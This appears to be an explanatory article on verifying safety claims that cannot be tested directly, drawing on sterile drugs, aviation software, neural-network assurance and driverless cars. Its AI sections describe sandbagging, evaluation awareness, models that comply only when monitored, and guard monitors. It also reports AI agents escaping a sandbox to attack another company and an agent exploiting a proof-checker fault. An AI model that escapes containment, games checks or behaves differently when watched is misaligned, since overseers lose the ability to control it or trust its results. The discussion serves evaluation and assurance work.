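# Verifying AI safety properties that cannot be checked directly

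## Why some safety properties cannot be tested, and what is used instead

A safety property is a claim that a product or system will not cause a particular harm: that an injection carries no bacteria, that flight software will not fail in the air, or that an AI model will not help a stranger build a weapon. A direct check is a test or inspection that observes the property itself in the finished system. For many safety properties, nobody can do a direct check, or nobody can do enough of them to establish the claim. Regulators and engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Sterile medicines are a clear example because the arithmetic is short and the rules are public.

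### Sterile medicines

To test whether a vial of injectable medicine is sterile, a laboratory opens it, passes the contents through a fine filter or adds them to a culture medium, and waits at least 14 days to see whether anything grows. The vial can't be used afterwards, so laboratories test only a sample of each batch, and a sample can miss rare contamination. If 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated, there is about an 82% chance that 20 vials picked at random are all clean (0.99^20). The US medicines regulator, the FDA, gives another example in its 2004 guidance on aseptic processing (filling sterile containers in sterile surroundings), in which a batch of 10,000 units with ten contaminated has a 98% chance of passing a 20-unit test. About 10% of units must be contaminated before the standard sampling plan detects it nine times in ten.

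The target is far stricter than that. According to the *Recommendation on Sterility Testing* (2007) from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, a unit of a drug sterilised in its final container should generally have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being non-sterile. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, a laboratory would have to open about three million vials and find every one clean (the n for which 0.999999^n = 0.05). The batch in the FDA's example holds only 10,000 vials, so better laboratory technique would not solve the problem.

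After a series of contaminated infusion bottles in the 1970s, regulators and manufacturers began to shift their attention from the finished product to the process that makes it, according to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012). FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) explains that end-product tests can lack sensitivity, that some would destroy the product, and that quality "cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". It defines process validation as establishing documented evidence that gives a high degree of assurance that a process will consistently yield a product meeting its specifications. In practice, the manufacturer first shows that the equipment stays within its operating limits, then writes down what the trial runs must demonstrate, and then runs the process repeatedly, including under the worst conditions that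 normal operation allows. The manufacturer validates the process again after any change of equipment, formula or packaging that could affect the product.

Process control is a requirement on how people build, train or operate a system, which they take as evidence that the result is safe. For example, a rule may require every load to stay in the steriliser at a set temperature for a set time. The pharmacopoeias, the official books of drug standards, now rely mainly on process control. An older edition of the US Pharmacopeia, in its chapter *Sterility Tests*, says that sterility is ensured primarily by validating the process, and that the test procedures are not designed to ensure it by themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), on veterinary medicines, goes further. Its recitals rule out relying solely on end testing to demonstrate sterility,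 but under certain conditions they accept "parametric release", which means releasing a batch on its process data instead of an end test. Process control now ranks above direct testing, although the FDA stressed in 1987 that validation and testing are not mutually exclusive and that testing keeps a major role.

The substitute evidence supports the safety property only if a further claim, the linking assumption, is true. For a vial, the assumption is that this batch went through the process that the manufacturer validated, and that the process kills whatever was in the vial. Manufacturers can test part of this assumption. For isolators, the sealed cabinets in which some products are filled, the FDA describes placing a known quantity of test spores on various materials and in hard-to-reach places, running the decontamination cycle, and showing a reduction of normally four to six logs, which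 means that between one spore in ten thousand and one in a million survives. Manufacturers need to monitor other parts during production. They record line stoppages, unplanned interventions and momentary power cuts that could affect quality in the batch record, which the quality unit reviews before release. While someone is reaching in to adjust a machine, the process is no longer the one that the manufacturer validated, and the FDA notes that investigators have often attributed sterility failures to unusual or extensive interventions.

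Two more kinds of substitute recur in other fields. A procedural substitute is a measurable quantity, document, review or precaution that people accept in place of evidence about the property itself. For example, a manufacturer uses the particle count in a filling room's air to support claims about the vials, although the count describes only the room. Procedural substitutes overlap with process control. In this example, the requirement to keep the air clean is the control, and the count that documents it is the substitute. Several AI laws, including the EU AI Act, rely on procedural evidence. Deferred verification allows people to proceed now on the understanding that evidence gathered or examined later will confirm or refute the safety claim. The FDA's 1987 guideline included a version called retrospective validation, in which a company validates the process for a product already on the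 market using its accumulated production and test records.

*How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?*, a trade article in American Pharmaceutical Review, cites Luis Jimenez's analysis of enforcement data from 2004 to 2025, in which "lack of sterility assurance" was the primary cause of sterile drug recalls. The phrase appears to mean that evidence of sterility was missing, whether or not anyone found a microbe. If so, a faulty process record was enough to trigger a recall, as it should be in a system that relies on the process to establish sterility, and the recall figures don't show how many of the vials were contaminated.

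### Why direct checks fail

Sterility is hard to test because contamination is rare and the test destroys the items it examines. Other properties are hard to test for different reasons, and the reason matters because more testing helps with some obstacles but does almost nothing for others.

Rarity is the most tractable. Each extra sample buys a little more confidence, and the question is whether anyone can afford enough of them.

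Destroying a vial to test it does little harm, but testing a dangerous system may itself cause an accident. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that training and internally using a powerful AI model whose aims conflict with its developer's could lead to loss of control, in which case a test scheduled for after training comes too late.

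Testing can also fail because an AI model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. For instance, it may deliberately do badly at a hacking test, a practice known as sandbagging. More tests of the same kind then add little, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next. Researchers have tried "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart accept that bad behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates a problem, but consider good behaviour weak evidence because a sophisticated model might recognise the set-up.

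Some properties depend on a system's history, so examining the system as it is now cannot confirm them. The US Pharmacopeia distinguishes a batch that is sterile from one that "has been sterilized", and examining a sterile vial cannot show whether it went through the steriliser or happened to be free of microbes already. Trained models raise the same difficulty. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal to make developers prove that their systems are safe, describes two models with identical outputs across a set of situations. One learned in training to follow its developer's instructions, while the other learned, without anyone intending it, to follow them only when monitored. Behavioural tests in those situations cannot tell the two apart, so the proposal also calls for evidence about the model's internals and training.

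Finally, the evaluator may lack access. An evaluator who wants to outdo attackers may need a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. An outsider with an ordinary account has neither. Developers have reason to be careful about granting such access, because anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can do the same things to it.

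### Refuting a safety claim and proving one

Sterility rules give more weight to a positive test result than to a clean one. Under the US Pharmacopeia's rules, growth in the culture is conclusive evidence of failure. The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer to set aside a first positive only if it can show unequivocally that the laboratory caused it; if the evidence is unclear, the batch is rejected. Under the harmonised text for Europe, Japan and the United States, published in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic Q4B Annex 8 Sterility Test General Chapter* (2008), a clean result means only that no contaminating microbe was found in the sample examined, under the conditions of the test.

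The same lopsidedness holds for any claim of the form "this never happens", and logic explains why. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write the safety of a program P as

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The statement that a program P is safe means that for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. One input that causes a violation refutes the statement, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the program again. No finite list of passed tests can prove the statement, because it also covers inputs outside the list. Logicians call a statement of this "for all" form Π1, and its opposite, "there exists an input that breaks P", Σ1. A defender has to rule out every such input, because an attacker needs only one. For example, OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment, but in July 2026 its AI agents broke out of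 it and attacked the company Hugging Face, chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

A real computer has finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state. Kang and Kim grant this but argue that there are too many states to check in practice, because a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and n runs into the billions.

A proof can establish a "for all" statement. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts, that no single step of the program can break, and that rules out a violation. If all three parts check out, the program is safe for every input, however long it runs, and nobody has to check the inputs one by one. But the proof has its own linking assumptions, which can fail. The software that checks it must be sound, the mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definition must capture what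 people mean by safety, and the program in the proof must match the one that is deployed. In 2026 the maintainers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several faults that could let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had already exploited one of these faults to derive a falsehood.

Kang and Kim define assurance as all or nothing, depending on whether a proof is available. This definition suits mathematics but is too strict for most safety decisions. A regulator who tolerates one bad vial in a million, for example, has accepted some risk and wants to know how much remains. Tests that find no failures help answer that question, though how much they help ranges from a lot to hardly at all.

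### Tests of ability give lower bounds

One common form of the problem concerns what an AI model can do. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but safety arguments often need an upper bound on its ability. An inability argument, for example, holds that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm would require, and failed attempts do not prove that the ability is missing.

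Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the gap with a case from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory error, in a set of hacking tasks called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its attempts. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single try and 100% when allowed several. The first score depended on both the model's ability and the evaluators' skill at drawing it out, and evaluators could not tell from that score how much of the shortfall was due to each.

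They conclude that evaluations under the current approach cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, since no principled method exists for telling when testers have drawn out everything it can do. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where the risk depends on what attackers can get the model to do. Evaluators could in principle bound that risk if they were reliably better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, but they think this is extremely challenging in practice and infeasible if the weights leak. The exception does not cover a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester found. Further training can sometimes force a sandbagging model to show what it can do, but only on tasks for which people can write the training examples.

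The argument is persuasive against treating a failed test as an upper limit on what a model can do, but failed tests are still useful. A serious attempt by skilled evaluators with good tools and several months provides more evidence than an afternoon of prompting, and we can quantify the difference.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that there is a 5% chance that a system has a hidden fault, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Take 1,000 such systems, of which 50 are faulty. A test that catches half of all faults removes 25, leaving 975 systems that pass, 25 of them faulty. The chance that a system with a clean result is faulty is therefore 25 in 975, or 2.6%. In general, with p for the prior chance of a fault and c for the share of faults that the test catches, the chance that remains is

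p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

| Share of faults the test catches | Chance of a fault after a clean result, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 18% (20 vials, 1% of the batch contaminated) | 4.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

A clean result from a weak test barely changes the probability of a fault. More tests help only if they miss different faults. Clean results from two independent tests that each catch half of faults lower the probability from 5% to 1.3%. If the second test has the same blind spot as the first, the probability stays at 2.6%, the same as after one test.

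Much therefore depends on c, which cannot be learned from a clean result. Microbiologists measure their test's sensitivity by adding microbes on purpose. The rules in the European Medicines Agency's text require the laboratory to add small numbers of named microbes, at most 100 colony-forming units, to the culture medium, and separately to a trial run with the product present, to confirm that they grow. If they do not grow with the product present, the product may be suppressing them, in which case a clean result would not be evidence that the product is free of microbes. *Affirmative safety* describes a similar test for AI, in which a developer's tools are applied to perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them trained to deceive, to see whether the tools can identify the deceptive ones when all the models' outputs are identical. This test would be worth doing, but it also relies on a linking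 assumption, that deception researchers create on purpose resembles deception that arises by accident. That kind of assumption is much harder to defend for AI models than for a laboratory strain of *Staphylococcus*.

The 5% was also an assumption. A new kind of system may have no record from which to estimate it, and one careful person could start from 1% and another from 30%.

### Safety cases

When no single test can show whether a system is safe, someone has to explain what the evidence shows as a whole. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a company that wants to offer a model to the public might argue that the model cannot help with a nerve agent, citing its test results and the reasons for trusting them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the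 method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make developers think through the safety of the whole system.

A safety case has four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. It starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Its conclusion must be about outcomes, so testing the model with the best available methods provides evidence at most. The developer must still argue that passing those tests makes harm unlikely enough. This requires writing down the assumptions that connect test results to outcomes, so that reviewers can challenge them.

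Buhl and colleagues sketch such a document for a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch uses an inability argument, in which experts set red lines for dangerous abilities and evaluations show that the model stays below them. To allow for later discoveries, it adds a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding and for some additional training. After that, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound.

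None of the listed evidence measures a probability of one in ten million, and the margin depends on a forecast of how much more people will get out of the model, which jumped from 5% to 71% in the hacking example. Writing the case down fixes neither weakness, but it lets a careful reader see both. Critics of safety cases in older industries doubt that enough people read them closely. They argue that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, and that a poor one gives false assurance. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether it works and note that such evidence is hard to produce.

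## Aircraft software: certifying a failure rate too low to measure

Software helps to fly every modern airliner, and on many types it carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Testing doesn't destroy software as it does a vial of medicine, so engineers can run it as often as they like. The only obstacle to measuring its failure rate is that failures are rare. More testing helps, but regulators ask for a rate so low that measuring it would take far more testing than anyone could carry out.

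### One failure in a billion hours

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It must be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all airplanes of that type. Engineers take this to mean a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

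There are two common ways to arrive at the figure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the life of a fleet, which for a modern type is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together, and divides it among roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Either way, the target applies to each condition separately. The target is less extravagant than it sounds, because an aircraft has many critical systems, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%.

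Engineers can measure how often hardware parts wear out and combine the figures. Software does not wear out, but it fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the start.

### Why testing cannot show it

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written for NASA, sets out a simple model in which a program receives K inputs an hour, each with the same small probability p of exposing a fault. The program's chance of running for T hours without failing is (1 − p)^(KT), which is almost exactly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

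Now suppose that a test of T hours produces no failures. A low failure rate would explain that, but so would a higher one and some luck. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing is the 95% upper bound:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per hour |
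|---|---|
| 1,000 hours (six weeks on one rig) | 3 in 1,000 |
| 88,000 hours (ten years on one rig) | 3.4 in 100,000 |
| 8.8 million hours (ten years on 100 rigs) | 3.4 in 10 million |
| 3 billion hours (340,000 years on one rig) | 1 in a billion |

Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

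Running the software faster than real time helps a little. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) grant that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But the simulator may not reproduce real flying, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may be incorrect.

Testers can also extrapolate from the bugs already found. As they fix a program, the gaps between failures lengthen, and a "reliability growth model" projects the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs, and the fitted curve reached the aviation target after 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent bugs show up first, and the rare ones that remain take much longer to find.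 Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A third idea is to copy hardware redundancy. Several teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate versions still improve reliability, but nobody can measure by how much at the level required. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing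 would probably show no joint failure, and the tester might well conclude that the versions were independent.

### What prior belief can add

All of this assumes that the tester knows only how the software ran during the test. Engineers usually also know who wrote it, how carefully they worked, and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results.

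Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior opinion. After T hours without a failure, this observer should assign a probability of T/(T + t) to another t hours without one. When t equals T, that probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours justify even odds on the next thousand. They then ask what an observer with some prior opinion would have to believe to give even odds of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must already put the chance at 46% before the test, which raises it by only four percentage points.

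The obvious source for such a belief is the development method's track record. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and we started out ignorant about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. "Success" here means that the earlier products actually reached the ultra-low failure rate, and for most methods nobody has recorded whether they did.

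Bloomfield and Rushby get more from prior belief by applying it to the absence of faults instead of to a failure rate. Fault-free software never fails, however long it flies, so this belief supports predictions over more flying hours. If engineers are 95% sure that the software has no faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would be enough to make a failure-free first year likely. The first year's flying then supports a prediction for the second, and so on, which is a form of deferred verification.

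The scheme's assurance comes nearly all from the initial 95% confidence that the software has no faults. Before any testing, the chance of a failure is at most 5%, since only faulty software can fail. After n clean hours, by Bayes' rule, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most about 3.6%. The billion-hour target allows only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure over the first 100,000 hours. To guarantee that in the worst case, engineers would need to be about 99.99% sure at the outset that the software had no faults. No test provides that much confidence, so it has to come from the way people built the software.

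### DO-178C, step by step

The standard for developing aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It works by controlling the development process. First, engineers outside the software team list the ways each aircraft function could fail, rate the severity of the effects, and assign the software a level to match.

| Effect of the failure | Severity | Software level | Objectives to meet |
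|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | Major | C | 62 |
| Slight loss of safety margin or extra work | Minor | D | 26 |
| None | No safety effect | E | 0 |

The team then writes down what the software must do, refines this into detailed requirements, and writes code from those. It records the links between requirements and code, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. The team must remove or explain any code that has no such requirement.

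People review each stage against the one before. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. This independence applies to 30 of the 71 objectives at level A and to five objectives at level C.

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the thrust reversers may deploy only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations,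 but as few as 11 tests can satisfy the criterion. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

The standard does not require an estimate of the probability that the software will fail. An earlier edition, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, concludes that no existing technique could estimate the probability of remaining software errors reliably enough for certification, so it sets no numerical requirement for them. The FAA guidance allows for this by defining a mistake in design or code as an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Manufacturers calculate probabilities for failures and deal with errors through "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected them.

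In Littlewood and Strigini's reading, the rules require a very low failure probability but, because nobody can prove that software achieves it, accept some other method that is insufficient. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computing, quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as conceding that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

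### Whether the process works

The best evidence for DO-178C is that airliners are very safe. Goodloe's NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* credits decades of such practices with "extraordinarily safe systems", and Bloomfield and Rushby also think the safety record justifies the method.

The safety record is reassuring, but it isn't enough on its own to establish the claimed failure rate. If a type has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophe caused by software, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of three per 100 million hours, still 30 times the target. The record also depends on safeguards outside the software. Under the fail-safe principle in the FAA's guidance, designers assume that any single part may fail on any flight and make sure that the aircraft survives. Pilots catch some faults, and airlines report incidents so that manufacturers can fix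 the cause before it kills anyone. It is hard to say how much of the safety is due to traceability and coverage, because there is no comparison fleet built without them.

Critics have pressed this point for more than 30 years. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found "little hard evidence" that the practices recommended in safety standards improve the odds of success. They were especially frustrated that nobody was collecting such evidence, for example by recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. They also noticed that people defended the status quo by citing their own 1993 argument, saying that since no one can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard was right not to require it. They replied that even a dispute about which practices work best is a dispute about probabilities. They added that good practice is evidence that software may be perfect, and that the standards wrongly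 treat it as evidence for a particular failure rate.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) told a software engineering conference that the field still has no systematic understanding of the relative merits of its assurance methods.

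The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated a link between the process and the failure rate. The process may still be useful, and regulators would be unwise to abandon a method with this record for an untried one. But the record comes from conventional software in conventional aircraft, so it gives much less support for using the method on something new.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

DO-178C checks software against its requirements. If the requirements are wrong, a team can meet every objective and still deliver a dangerous system.

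Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. That sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both times, MCAS worked as its requirements specified and pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crews lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

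Those requirements depended on a judgement about severity. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement, but without the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore never faced the simultaneous warnings that the accident crews did. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator session years earlier, and had considered the result catastrophic.

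The fail-safe principle forbids any single failure that leads to catastrophe, so if the rating had been "catastrophic", Boeing could not have let one sensor trigger MCAS. More code reviews or fuller test coverage would only have confirmed that MCAS behaved as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby count the accidents among "system failures", in which parts that meet their own requirements combine to cause a disaster. They think the assumptions about a system's surroundings, including its human operators, are often the most error-prone part of the whole engineering effort. Shaw similarly complains that most assurance methods look at code specifications and neglect whether the system is fit for its purpose.

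Unlike the failure rate, this linking assumption could be checked directly. Boeing could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the alarms it triggers, and timed their responses. Congress partly addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance in 2024 to emphasise that applicants must clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The MAX returned to service after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event.

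### Neural networks and learning assurance

With conventional software, engineers can at least say what each line of code is for. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot trace any particular weight to a requirement, because a training program adjusted the weights until the outputs fitted a set of examples.

Goodloe traces the difficulty to a missing specification. A developer who trains a network to recognise birds may have gigabytes of photographs, but nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a hummingbird, so testers have no precise standard for judging the network's output on new images. Code coverage also loses its value, because a neural network's code has so few branches that a handful of images may exercise all of it. Some researchers instead count the neurons that tests activate, but Goodloe considers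 this kind of coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

One property that researchers can write down is robustness. For a network N and an input x₀,

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

In words, any image that differs from x₀ by no more than a small amount δ receives the same label as x₀. Software can prove this for small networks, but so far the proofs don't scale to large ones. The proofs also don't show that the label is correct, which matters most. A network that labels a lorry and every similar image as a cloud is perfectly robust by this definition.

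Goodloe advises using machine learning first for tasks that engineers already know how to specify. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft which way to turn or climb. People have built such systems by conventional means, which gives engineers a standard for testing a network that does the same work.

The European regulator, EASA, takes a broader approach called learning assurance. Its definition is similar to the FAA's definition of development assurance, but the errors to find and correct are those in a data-driven learning process, and the developer must also show that the trained model can handle new inputs. The developer first describes the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the range of weather, light and runways for a landing camera. The developer then collects and labels data, and shows that they are accurate and cover those conditions.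 After that, the developer documents the training, tests the model on data kept apart from it, and checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version used in development. Traceability is still part of the process, but it now links requirements to data and data to the trained model.

By the 3/T rule, if a model makes no mistakes on a million independent test images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is three per million images. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the bound allows about one error every nine hours. A single misread image need not endanger anyone, because the rest of the system can compare it with the images before and after. But testing on stored data alone still falls far short of the target, so the process again has to provide the remaining assurance.

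The linking assumption is that the data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. If the developer forgot low sun over wet tarmac, the test images probably lack it too, and the model will pass. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, but its false assumptions about the world were in the requirements rather than the data. Learning assurance does force the developer to describe the operating conditions so that others can challenge them. However, the best evidence for DO-178C is its safety record, and learning assurance doesn't have one yet.

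The rules are also new. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 the agency turned its approach into a formal regulatory proposal, with comments due by February 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the start of 2026. Its first edition covers models that developers train in advance and then freeze.

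### Guarding the AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can give a neural network the assurance that aviation requires, and would design the aircraft not to need it. A simpler system, the guard, monitors the network and takes over if the network is about to do something unsafe. Engineers build the guard from conventional software and assure it with the usual methods. If the guard is good enough, the safety of the whole system depends very little on the network.

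Other industries have long used this idea. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance never allowed a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection.

This approach suits an uncrewed aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can steer it back, whatever the network outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a self-driving car, whose guard has to detect pedestrians. That usually takes machine learning, so the guard has the same problem as the system it guards. A simple emergency brake avoids this problem, but it covers only some of the hazards, and drivers will not tolerate one that often brakes when there is no danger.

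Designers could use two different networks and hope that they fail on different occasions. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that there is no feasible way to confirm this independence. Both networks may fail on scenes that are hard to interpret, just as several of Knight and Leveson's versions sometimes failed on the same input.

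In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby extend the argument to general-purpose models and urge policymakers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They call the alignment of opaque models intractable, and want regulators to require outside monitoring, separation between components and fail-safe design. The advice is sound where someone can define the unsafe action simply enough for ordinary software to recognise it. A program can check whether a drone has crossed a boundary, but it is much harder to write one that tells whether an answer about chemistry helps a student or a poisoner. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify for such open-ended work, and expect that the guards for it will often need AI themselves.

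## Driverless cars: putting the system into service to find out whether it is safe

Driverless taxis in the United States faced no federal test comparable to the one an airliner's software must pass before the aircraft carries passengers. Traditional federal vehicle standards do not address automated driving, as Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explain, and states such as California issued permits before anyone knew how often the cars would kill someone. Companies put the cars on the road, and the miles they drove became the evidence of how safe they were. This is the clearest case of deferred verification, because evidence has accumulated for several years and anyone can compare it with what people assumed at the start.

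### How many miles it would take

Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. If they were exactly as deadly as human drivers, their chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

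n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the 3/T bound from aircraft software, with miles in place of hours. A single death during the test driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

A fleet that passes this test has shown only that it is probably no worse than people. To show that it is better, the fleet needs

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

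where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the fleet's true rate. The two numbers in the bracket set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. Because the difference between the rates is squared, a fleet that is only slightly better than people needs an enormous number of miles to prove it.

| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
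|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its own death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | about 500 years |
| A death rate 5% below the human one | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the first test. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

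The death rate for human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic. A fleet that had driven 250 million miles without a death would pass a test based on the pandemic rate, which requires 219 million miles, but not one based on the 2013 rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that other methods might not establish it either. They recommended pilot studies and regulation designed from the start to change as evidence came in.

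### Starting without the miles

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first ran its cars with trained operators who could take the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million such miles and includes simulated collisions, which are estimates of what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. According to the paper, the company tracked minor crashes because they happen much more often than severe ones and so can be measured over fewer miles. The 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity crashes, but not to draw conclusions about deaths.

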